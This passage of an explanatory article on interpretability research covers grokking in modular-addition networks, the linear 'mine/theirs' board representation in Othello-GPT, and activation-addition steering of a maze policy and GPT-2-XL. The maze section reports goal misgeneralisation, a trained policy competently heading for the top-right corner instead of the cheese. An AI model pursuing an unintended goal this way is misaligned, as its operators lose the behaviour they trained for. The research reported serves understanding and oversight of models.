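Parts of the network remained unexplained. The five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the scores, and 79 neurons did not fit a single frequency well. In the post, Nanda also described a group of neurons that were active on every input and whose purpose was unclear.

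### What happened before the jump

Knowing the algorithm let Nanda and colleagues look for it earlier in training, and they defined two measures for this. Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the scores except a constant and the waves in $x+y$ at the key frequencies. It falls once the algorithm works, whatever else the network is doing. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the waves at those frequencies. It is low while the network relies on memorisation, and rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm.

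During the first 1,400 epochs, the memorization phase, training loss and excluded loss fell together, and the key frequencies contributed nothing. Over the next 8,000 epochs, training loss stayed near zero and test loss stayed high, but excluded loss rose, restricted loss began to fall, and the weights shrank. The paper calls this phase circuit formation, where a circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation. In the last phase, cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the network lost the memorized solution, test loss fell sharply, and the weights shrank faster.

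The jump in test performance was therefore the end of a gradual process. For much of the plateau, the network already contained a working adder, but leftover memorisation masked its effect on unseen pairs. When the researchers removed the frequencies the adder didn't use, accuracy rose much earlier in training than it did in the unmodified network. This is good evidence against an earlier suggestion that training moves randomly among memorising solutions until it finds a general one by chance.

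Weight decay probably drives the change. Memorising takes more weight for every additional pair, while the cost of the circuit stays the same, so with enough pairs the circuit is the cheaper way to reach a given loss. The experiments mostly fit this:

- Without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a penalty or disturbance that discourages overfitting), the network never generalised.
- Training on 60% or more of the pairs led to generalisation straight away, and training on 10% or 20% led to none within 40,000 epochs.
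- With a modulus of 53 there are few pairs to memorise, and the network grokked only after the researchers raised the weight decay to 5.
- With a modulus of 401, 30% of the pairs is a lot of data, and the network generalised at once.

Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights could not. Nanda and colleagues guessed that this penalty favours using few neurons, whereas the Fourier algorithm needs many.

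In their survey, Barez and colleagues say that researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely for grokking. They also describe a 2023 account by Varma and colleagues that explains grokking as a competition between two circuits of different efficiency. Experiments confirmed new predictions from this account, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when trained further on too little data.

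These measures are hard to use as a warning system because both require the key frequencies, which Nanda read off the finished network and which differ from one training run to the next. A variant that tries all 56 frequencies doesn't need to know the key ones in advance, but it still assumes that the network uses the Fourier algorithm. According to the paper, none of the measures can predict when the jump will come.

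### From the post to the paper

The account of the algorithm barely changed between the August 2022 post and the conference version. The five key frequencies, the 95% of variance explained and the loss of $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$ are the same in both. But the emphasis changed a good deal. In the post, Nanda called the link between grokking and phase changes his most important claim. A phase change is a sudden drop in loss as a network acquires some ability, and it can happen even with unlimited data. In three further tasks, including five-digit addition, small transformers showed such drops when every example was new. When Nanda cut the data to several hundred examples and kept the weight decay, the same networks grokked.

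Nanda proposed that a circuit with several parts is nearly useless until all of them are in place. Improving any one part therefore helps little early in training, but each improvement makes the others more valuable, so progress accelerates. Memorising has no such slow start, so it comes first. In a part of the post labelled speculative, Nanda also suggested that large models learn through a great many small phase changes, which average out into a smooth curve. The paper leads with progress measures and keeps the three extra tasks and the explanation in its appendices.

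The paper mainly added tests on more networks, and Lawrence Chan did much of this work. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, each used a different set of three or four key frequencies. Further runs varied the number of layers, the modulus and the amount of data. Every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised used some version of the Fourier algorithm. The fit was looser with dropout, and at the lowest dropout rate the cosines explained only 71 to 74% of the variance in the scores.

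The paper also gave more exact measurements. Nanda wrote in the post that replacing neurons with their single-frequency formulas left the loss unchanged, whereas the paper reports a 3% increase. The post also mentions a second, tiny phase change at epoch 43,000 that Nanda couldn't explain, but the run described in the paper ends at 40,000 epochs. Nanda later credited peer review with making the experiments clearer, but not with most of the attention the work received.

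### The clock, the pizza and the disputed middle step

The first serious complication came within months. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. They named Nanda's algorithm the Clock, and found that it did not fit a transformer whose attention they had fixed to be uniform. Such a network can't use attention to multiply. It takes the midpoint of the two positions on the circle instead, which is

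$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(x-y)}{2}\right) \times \left(\cos\tfrac{w(x+y)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(x+y)}{2}\right).$$

The bracket depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network can find the answer by working out which line, or pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint is in. That needs an absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can provide, and the resulting score is

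$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(x-y)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(x+y-z)).$$

The new first factor can be tested, because it predicts that a single circle loses the sum when $x$ and $y$ are on opposite sides, where their midpoint is at the centre. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. Zhong and colleagues cut the network down to one circle at a time, and it failed at just the differences between $x$ and $y$ that the formula predicts, with an overall accuracy of 33%. With three circles, accuracy was 91%. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the one-circle scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

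As the researchers turned ordinary attention back on, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza-like to Clock-like behaviour. Only about a third of their successful one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, a less quoted result that may matter more. In others the numbers lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these unexplained. So the consistency that Nanda and Chan found across their runs doesn't extend to every way of training a small transformer to add.

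Two largely overlapping groups of researchers argued in later papers that Clock and Pizza are much the same. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compared transformers and plain MLPs of one to four layers. They describe all of them as approximating the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. A prime modulus such as 113 has no factors to use like this, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a band of candidates close together on its circle, and only the right answer is near the middle of every band.

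This description also explains why the networks use so few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues proved that with $m$ frequencies chosen at random, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For a modulus of 113, a lead of a tenth of $m$ and a probability of 90%, six frequencies are enough. Multiplying the modulus by ten adds only about two more. The number of frequencies in McCracken and colleagues' trained networks also grew logarithmically. MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding instead learn every available frequency, and the researchers don't know why.

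Whether this counts as one algorithm depends on how detailed a description has to be. Their template deliberately leaves open how the weights implement it, and in that paper Clock and Pizza remain different implementations. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further and argued that the Clock does not occur naturally in practice. They examined the inputs to the ReLU in the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The values formed a filled disc, as in the Pizza network, whereas the Clock would produce a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave the same result. MLPs that received the two numbers side by side instead formed a doughnut shape, which becomes the disc when flattened.

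That is strong evidence about the networks they examined, all with a modulus of 59. The new networks were trained on 90% of the pairs, with far weaker weight decay than Nanda used. The evidence doesn't overturn the measurements on the original network, where two heads did compute products. The disagreement is also partly about which activations to examine. Nanda and Chan fitted formulas to the neurons after the ReLU, where products of cosines appear even if there were none before it.

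He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out how neurons can manage without attention. The argument is easiest if each neuron squares its input instead of applying ReLU. Suppose that a neuron computes $(\cos(wx+\phi)+\cos(wy+\phi))^2$, where the phase $\phi$ shifts its waves along the circle, and that it adds to the score of $z$ in proportion to $\cos(wz+2\phi)$. The contribution of any one neuron is mostly wrong. But if the phases are evenly spread over many neurons, every term that still contains $\phi$ cancels, and the average is

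$$\tfrac12\cos(w(x+y-z)) + \tfrac14\cos(w(2x-z)) + \tfrac14\cos(w(2y-z)).$$

The first term is Nanda's formula. The other two boost the wrong answers $2x$ and $2y$, but with half the weight, so the right answer scores highest once the network adds up enough frequencies. He and colleagues also found the required phase doubling in trained ReLU networks, and they liken the process to a majority vote.

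So the circle, the small set of frequencies and the final scoring rule have held up best, at least for networks that learn circular embeddings. The step between the embeddings and the scoring rule varies, and researchers still disagree about how to describe it.

### How general and how early

Other work tested the result on different groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members. Addition modulo $p$ is one example, and the shuffles of a list form another. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the algorithm to all finite groups and reported that networks consistently learned it, though the particular circuits and the order in which they formed were arbitrary. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues later found a different mechanism in networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions, so this generalisation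 has held up less well than the original result.

The basic pattern keeps reappearing in networks trained on addition. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found embeddings with few frequencies in two kinds of MLP and a transformer, although with only one run of each. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared networks trained with different learning rules on addition modulo 31. Their scores agreed about as well as those of networks that shared a rule and differed only in their starting weights.

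Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found that the input weights of ReLU MLPs were close to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value instead of varying smoothly. To test how early the algorithm is present, Swaroop trained some networks on data in which 30% of the answers were wrong. These networks never generalised, and scored 0.40% on unseen pairs. When Swaroop replaced each neuron's weights with perfect waves that had the same main frequency and phases, the networks scored 95.8%.

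The procedure shows that the original networks' weights already held the right frequencies and phases. Because it supplies the shape of the waves itself, it does not show that those networks could nearly add. Networks that Swaroop rebuilt from just after they had memorised clean training data also did far better than the originals. This result, obtained by a quite different method from restricted loss, supports the claim that the circuit comes before the jump.

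How the circuit begins to form is less clear. In the post, Nanda guessed that training mostly strengthens fragments of the circuit already present by chance in the random starting weights. He and colleagues have since proved something close to this for two-layer networks: within each neuron, the frequency that starts out largest and best aligned comes to dominate the others. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this analysis describes the weights in terms of waves from the outset, so it can't fully explain why training on a table of sums produces waves.

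### What a toy network can show about a large one

Nanda and Lieberum recovered a complete and unexpected algorithm from trained weights, which until then it was reasonable to doubt anyone could do. Other groups studied their own networks and confirmed much of what Nanda and Lieberum found.

This result is weaker evidence that the same approach will work on a language model. The network needed only one circuit for its one task. The researchers knew the correct answer to every input and could test all 12,769 of them, which also made the Fourier analysis possible. A language model has far too many possible inputs for that, and most of its tasks have no exact formula to compare with its weights. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged the manual effort involved and how specific their measures were to one task. They were unsure whether full explanations would ever scale to large models, and thought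 it more plausible that small models would help researchers recognise fragments of large ones. The best example was the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated text by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it. Researchers had worked it out in small models before using it to study larger ones.

The later disputes suggest a further difficulty. Zhong et al. and Moisescu-Pareja et al. examined the same published weights and had the full list of inputs, but they disagreed about which algorithm the network used.

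## Othello-GPT: a probe that revised a peer-reviewed reading

In March 2023, Nanda posted a new interpretation of another group's result on Othello-GPT, a network with about 25 million parameters. Nobody has reverse-engineered it as completely as the modular addition network, and the evidence about it comes mostly from probes and edits to its activations.

### A model that had never seen a board

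Two players play Othello on an 8-by-8 board, starting with four discs in the centre. Black moves first. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can flip discs several squares away, and a disc can flip many times in a game.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022, published at ICLR 2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games in which both sides picked legal moves at random. Each move was one token, naming one of the 60 squares outside the centre. The model only had to predict the next move, and it wasn't given the board, the rules or which squares are next to each other. Since the moves were random, its best strategy was to spread its probability evenly over the legal ones, so it learned to play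 legally but not well.

On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not simply memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the residual stream, a vector of 512 numbers. Linear probes did badly, getting 20.4% of squares wrong even in the best layer, compared with 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with two layers and a ReLU between them got only 1.7% wrong. A two-layer probe can do some calculation of its own, but its error on the untrained network was still about 25%, so the low error depended on what the network had learned in training.

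The researchers tested whether the model used this information by editing its activations. They chose a square, adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the two-layer probe's prediction for that square changed, let the next layer run, and repeated the adjustment in each later layer. For an edited board with $N$ legal moves, they counted the illegal moves among the model's top $N$ predictions plus the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 edits, the model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the unedited model. Over another 1,000 edits, to boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

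The model seemed to represent the board internally, and Li and colleagues concluded that this representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". Their conclusion was reasonable, since linear probes had failed, two-layer probes had worked, and edits made through the two-layer probes had changed the model's moves. If correct, it was also a problem for mechanistic interpretability, much of which assumes that networks store features as directions.

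In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda mentions a separate discussion that he heard about only afterwards. As he understood it, Chris Olah, a co-author of the Elhage paper, had predicted on record that the probe was doing some calculation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the Othello paper, thought the representation really was nonlinear.

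### From one neuron to a new probe

Nanda also leaned towards a linear representation, but he started with activation patching rather than a probe. He took the first 30 moves of an arbitrary game and changed only the last one, from H0 to G0 (he numbered the columns from zero), which made a move to C0 illegal. He then patched activations from the original run into the changed run to see which would restore the model's score for C0. One neuron, number 1393 in layer 5, restored 75% of the score by itself. When he patched in the other direction, no single neuron was necessary. He attributed this to dropout during training, which encourages redundancy.

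He then collected the 30 or so positions in which this neuron was most active, the top 1% of his sample. Some had black on D1 and white on E2, and others had the reverse. But when he swapped the colours on every other move, the pattern became consistent. D1 held a disc of the player who had just moved, and E2 held a disc of the player about to move. C0, D1 and E2 lie on one diagonal, so this pattern makes C0 a legal move. The neuron seemed to detect "theirs on D1, mine on E2", whichever colour "mine" was.

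This suggested to Nanda that the linear probes had failed because the players take turns. Without checking more neurons, he trained separate linear probes for black's turns and white's. They were nearly perfect on mid-game positions, and the colour directions for the two players were almost exactly opposite. The model represented whether the disc on each square belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

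Four turns are enough to show why this makes a linear probe for colour fail. For a given square, let $m$ be 1 if its disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is.

| Turn | About to move | Disc on the square | $m$ | $t$ | $m \times t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | White | Black | −1 | −1 | 1 |
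| 3 | Black | White | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | White | White | 1 | −1 | −1 |

A probe that reads a positive $m$ as "black" is right on turns 1 and 3 and wrong on turns 2 and 4. Reversing its sign swaps which turns it gets wrong. Adding whose turn it is as an input, $t$, doesn't help either. Suppose the probe computes $am + bt + c$, which should be positive for black and negative for white. On turns 1 and 2 it gives $a+b+c$ and $-a-b+c$. Both must be positive, so their sum, $2c$, must be positive. On turns 3 and 4 it gives $-a+b+c$ and $a-b+c$. Both must be negative, so $2c$ must be negative. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions. A probe for "mine" only has to read off $m$.

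The disc's colour is $m \times t$, and a two-layer probe can compute that with two neurons:

$$m \times t = \text{ReLU}(m+t) + \text{ReLU}(-m-t) - 1.$$

Nanda guessed that the two-layer probes had learned something like this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which retells the Othello experiments as evidence for world models, cautions that the nonlinear probe, rather than the model, may have computed the board. On Nanda's account, the probe did one multiplication per square, but the model had already done the hard part, which was keeping track of all the flips.

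The example also roughly explains the size of the linear probes' error. On average over a game, about half the squares are empty, and a linear probe can recognise those. If it did no better than chance on the colour of each disc, it would get about a quarter of all squares wrong.

### Negating one coordinate

The new probe gave Nanda a much simpler way to edit the board. Let $x$ be the residual stream after layer 4 and $d$ a vector of length 1 pointing from "theirs" to "mine" for one square. The edit is

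$$x \leftarrow x - (1+s)(x \cdot d)\,d,$$

which multiplies the coordinate along $d$ by $-s$ and changes nothing at right angles to it. With $s = 1$, a coordinate of 3 becomes −3.

Nanda tried $s = 1$ first, and it worked. In later attempts, the size of $s$ mattered a fair amount, one edit worked better at layer 3, and flipping two discs at once had a weaker effect. Moves that an edit had made legal also tended to get lower probabilities than moves that were already legal. In the games he looked at, an ordinary legal move had a log probability of about −2 and an illegal one about −11. An edit that raised a move's log probability from −11 to −4 would increase its probability from about 0.002% to 2%, still well below the 14% that legal moves normally got.

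Nanda called the interventions the weakest part of the work. They were the first few case studies he had tried, and the project's core results had taken about 20 hours. His probes also had an easier task than the original ones because he left out the first and last five moves of each game. He listed several things to clean up, including training one probe on both players' turns and running the interventions on the original benchmark.

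### What the systematic tests corrected

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) did both within the year and was presented at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language networks. Lee ran all the paper's experiments, and Wattenberg, whose expectation had been wrong, was now a co-author. Separately, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own Othello models and compared the same two sets of labels in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*. They cited Nanda's post but described it as lacking an interpretable representation, although its main finding was the representation in terms of "mine" and "theirs".

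The table gives the share of squares that each kind of probe got right in its best layer.

| Study | Linear, black/white | Two-layer, black/white | Linear, mine/theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 79.6% | 98.3% | – |
| Nanda and colleagues | 75.0% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Hazineh and colleagues | 75.8% | – | 99.5% |

The original measurements still held. Linear probes for black and white failed, two-layer probes worked, and edits changed the moves. The mistake was inferring from the linear probes' failure that the model doesn't store the board linearly. Correcting it strengthened the paper's main claim, because a linear probe can compute so little on its own.

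Changing the labels until a linear probe succeeds could make the linear representation hypothesis too easy to save. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge something close to this problem with an analogy from Wattenberg. If a network computing gravity has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects, that neuron could be called a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. Probe accuracy can't settle which description is right. The problem is less serious here than it might be elsewhere because one simple relabelling worked across the whole board, Olah had predicted a linear representation without knowing what the labels would be, and the new labels also had to pass the editing benchmark.

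For that test, Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" to the residual stream at every layer. When they flipped a disc this way, the model made 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no edit. When they erased a disc, it made 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method and 2.73 with no edit. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, also rebuilt the linear probes and used them to make nearly perfect edits. These edits could have failed, because the direction that a probe uses to read a square's state can differ from the direction that changes it.

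Editing only a few layers worked less well, possibly because later layers still used information written before the edit or because the model partly reversed the edit. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the residual stream to scratch paper on which several layers build the board while others are already using it. One layer may therefore be enough to read the board, but changing how the model uses it can require edits at several layers.

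Linear directions also let Nanda and colleagues trace how the model computes part of the board state. A square outside the centre is empty until somebody plays there, so the model only needs to look up past moves to tell whether it is filled. They found that after a move to a square, the first layer's attention heads write a vector that points almost directly away from that square's "empty" direction. The probe told empty squares from filled ones with 76.8% accuracy before those heads and 98.9% after them.

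### What a probe can prove and what an edit adds

An accurate linear probe proves that the information is there and that the network has already done any nonlinear work needed to extract it, but not that later layers use it. Hazineh and colleagues found a clear example in their smallest model, which had one layer and one attention head. It predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from it, yet editing that internal board did not steer its moves. In their eight-layer model, the probes were nearly at their most accurate in the last two layers, but edits there had no effect. Edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game.

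A successful edit shows that later layers use the direction in the way its label implies. After the edit, the model's moves became the legal moves for a different board position. If the edit had only damaged the model, its moves would have become worse in some arbitrary way.

The model may not rely on its board representation alone. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the whole board first became readable with the layer where the correct moves did. From about move 30, the moves were often readable in an earlier layer. Nanda and colleagues suspected that the model has simpler methods for late positions, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Edits to late positions still worked in their tests, with 0.112 errors against 1.988 for the unedited model. Hazineh and colleagues had little success with such edits, perhaps because they edited one layer at a time.

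### Many local rules

Neither method explains how the model works out the board. A person would update the board after each move, but a transformer with eight layers can't take 60 steps in a row.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024), a forum post from Nanda's MATS group, argued that the model combines many local rules instead of following one compact algorithm. For example, one neuron in layer 1 pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. That is often right, since the opponent has just played A4 and may have flipped the discs next to it. But the neuron also fires when B4 or C4 should still be "mine", and later layers then have to correct the mistake. Unlike a general understanding of flipping, the rule doesn't carry over to other parts of the board. Lin and colleagues also found neurons that respond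 to patterns making one particular move legal, much like Nanda's neuron 1393. They could not rule out that the model also has a compact algorithm.

Readers pointed out that Othello-GPT's method may already be close to the best its architecture allows. If layer 5 completes the board at move 20, only layer 6 and above can read that board at move 21, and layer 5 has already had to complete the next one by then. The model must therefore work from unfinished boards. That seems right as far as it goes, and it means that "a bag of heuristics" can also be "a representation of the board", because many unreliable rules can together produce an accurate one.

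Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, measured how much of the model such rules cover. They fitted each neuron with a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The model still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced these well-explained neurons with their trees, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the neurons altogether.

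They also switched off only the neurons tied to one pattern and watched the move that the pattern makes legal. Outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions, compared with 8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. So the neurons do what their rules describe, but in most positions the rest of the model still gave the move substantial probability. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 have no compact rule, and Singh and colleagues cite work by Maar on circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move without following such rules.

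### Does it have a world model?

Much of the interest in Othello-GPT came from a larger dispute about whether a network trained to predict the next token only learns surface statistics or can learn a world model, a representation of whatever produced its data. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) argued firmly that it can learn a world model. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

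Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found some order in what had looked like a collection of unrelated directions. An ordinary linear probe has 192 of them, three for each of the 64 squares. Their probe instead learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each state, and scores the combination as

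$$r_s^\top B f_c,$$

where $B$ is a table of numbers computed linearly from the activations. This reached 99% accuracy with 58% as many parameters. When they compressed the ordinary probes to the same size, accuracy fell to 85%. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among the learned vectors were also its neighbours on the board, well above what control probes produced. Lee and colleagues are careful not to claim that the model itself stores squares and colours separately.

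The most serious challenge came from a different kind of test, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). The paper gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained Othello models further on small samples of these labels, and examined how they generalised. A model that applies what it learned about the board to a new task should give the same label to two games that reach the same board, and should not treat different boards as if they were the same. Learning Othello did not help the transformer on the first measure and made it worse on the second. On scales where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an identical transformer without the earlier Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

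The models tended to group different boards that had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. They concluded that the models often recover only "enough of" the board to find the next move.

This does not contradict the probes, which test whether the board can be recovered from the activations. Vafa and colleagues tested what further training builds on. A model could easily pass one test and fail the other if its last layers mostly hold the legal moves. That explanation fits the finding that edits to the last layers do nothing. But the result does limit the claim to Othello-GPT having a representation of the board that it uses for the task it was trained on, which is less than many people mean by a world model.

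The training data also matters. Li and colleagues trained a second model on about 110,000 championship games, and the board decoded from it was much less accurate. Even the two-layer probes got 9.4% of squares wrong, and 5.17% of the model's top predictions were illegal moves. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that a 2024 study by Vafa found that a model trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. The study also found that replacing even a small fraction of the model's moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. The model trained on random games did not have these problems, so the best-known results apply only to that model, which had 20 million games and no strategy to learn.

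Even that version gets less reliable as the board fills up. The original 0.01% error rate counted only its top choice, so Cao and colleagues added up the probability it gives to all illegal moves. The total stayed low for most of the game but reached 7.1% by move 58.

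## Activation addition: steering a maze solver and GPT-2-XL

Nanda edited Othello-GPT's activations to test what a probe had found. In early 2023, Alex Turner and a team that included MATS trainees edited activations without using a probe. They ran a network on two inputs, subtracted one set of activations from the other, added or subtracted the difference in later forward passes, and watched what changed. Researchers now call this method activation addition. The team first used it on a network that solves mazes, then extended it to GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, in a forum post on 13 May 2023.

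### The cheese vector

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the maze network to study goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. A mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of a maze and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 corner. When Langosco and colleagues put it elsewhere, the trained network sometimes steered the mouse to the cheese and sometimes to the top right.

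The network has 3.5 million parameters. It takes an image of the whole maze and assigns a probability to each of five actions: moving in one of the four directions or staying put. It is convolutional, so it applies the same small filters at every place in the image. Its activations therefore form grids, called channels, that roughly keep the maze's layout. Turner's team worked at a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 activations.

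They ran the network on a maze with the mouse at the start, ran it again on the same maze without the cheese, and took the difference:

$$v = h_{\text{cheese}} - h_{\text{no cheese}}$$

They then subtracted $v$ at that layer wherever the mouse went and ran the remaining layers as usual. On the starting square, the result is trivial because $h_{\text{cheese}} - v$ is exactly $h_{\text{no cheese}}$. Once the mouse has moved, the activations are different, so the same subtraction may no longer make sense.

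In 100 mazes, the team measured the network's choice at the fork where the path to the cheese leaves the path to the top right. The intervention reduced the median probability of turning towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005. When the team added random numbers of a similar size instead, the mouse's movements became incoherent, so the effect wasn't just the result of damaging the network.

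Adding $v$ instead of subtracting it had almost no effect, which is odd if $v$ represents a general desire for cheese. A vector from one maze also usually failed in another. Peli Grietzer, one of the team, suggested that subtracting $v$ hides the cheese at one particular place, while adding it only gives the network information it already has about visible cheese. If so, a vector should transfer between mazes with the cheese in the same place, and it did when the cheese was within about two tiles of its original position. Subtracting the vector had the same effect on behaviour as removing the cheese in many mazes, but not in a few. Turner recalled in a comment that only this layer had given good results.

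On 31 March, Turner posted a second vector, which came from comparing a maze with an altered copy whose open path reached further into the top-right corner. Adding it drew the mouse towards that corner, but subtracting it did not drive the mouse away. When the team added this vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, they got both effects. One reader pointed out that the new vector might change what the network perceives, such as how far up the maze goes, without changing its goals.

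### Moving the mouse with one number

The cheese vector also led the team to a more precise edit. Grietzer and Turner inspected the 128 channels and found 11 whose positive activations visibly tracked the cheese's location. In channel 55, the activation at the cheese was normally about 0.6. When they set a single activation in that channel to about 5.5, the mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze. According to the post, this worked reliably in the upper right of the maze and less reliably elsewhere.

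Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) measured how well the edits steered the network to a target square in the preprint that followed in October, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They scored each target square by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps that lead straight to it. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

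They also replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from other mazes. The most probable action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when it had the cheese in the same place. The second figure should be close to zero if the channels carried only the cheese's location.

One result was weaker in the preprint than in the post. The post used four distances to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese and was right in 83.3% of mazes, compared with 69.1% for always guessing that it would. But one distance had the opposite effect from what the team expected, and they couldn't explain it. In the preprint, Mini and colleagues kept only three distances whose effects had the same sign in all 2,000 refits. These gave 82.4% accuracy against a baseline of 71.4%. The preprint still makes the more surprising claim, though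 more cautiously, that cheese close in a straight line attracts the mouse more, even after allowing for how many steps away it is.

Turner conjectured in the first maze post that the same trick would work on language models. He had given this a 60% chance early in the project, cut it to 35% when some other maze vectors failed, and raised it to 65% after further results.

### The recipe for a language model

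Activation addition on GPT-2-XL takes five steps:

1. Choose two short prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream at every position just before one chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second set of vectors from the first, position by position.
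4. Multiply the result by a number, the coefficient.
5. Run the model on a new prompt, add the result to the first positions of the residual stream just before the same layer, and let the forward pass continue.

The residual stream in GPT-2-XL is 1,600 numbers wide, but the post explains the addition as if it were one number wide. It starts with a single prompt, " wedding", which becomes two tokens because the software puts a start marker before every prompt. Suppose the activations before layer 6 are −10 at the marker and 36 at " wedding". The new prompt is "I love dogs", and $m$ is the activation at its marker.

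| | Marker | "I" | "love" | "dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the addition | $m$ | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| Added with coefficient 1 | −10 | +36 | 0 | 0 |
| Result | $m-10$ | 56 | 35 | 5 |
| Added with coefficient 2 | −20 | +72 | 0 | 0 |
| Result | $m-20$ | 92 | 35 | 5 |

The addition doesn't directly change the activations at "dogs", the position from which the model predicts the next word. Attention in later layers has to carry the information from "I" to "dogs".

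With a pair of prompts, the marker drops out. Attention only looks backwards, so the activation at the marker is the same whatever follows it, and the difference there is zero. The post's best-known vector is "Love" minus "Hate", added before layer 6 with a coefficient of 5:

$$h \leftarrow h + 5\,(h_{\text{Love}} - h_{\text{Hate}})$$

Given the prompt "I hate you because", the ordinary model continued with "you're a coward" and the steered model with "you're a wonderful person". Other vectors led GPT-2-XL to produce angry text, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, or describe a Berkeley resident with a large dragon collection. These examples are better than typical outputs because the team showed the best of three completions.

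Activation addition in effect overwrites the first word or two of the prompt, because the added vectors are so large. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked with a coefficient of 10, which made the added vector nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each part of a layer uses it, so roughly ten elevenths of the next layer's input at those positions came from the steering vector.

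### Is it just an extra word?

If the vector overwrites a position, the model may simply behave as though the word "wedding" were there. The team tested this in two ways.

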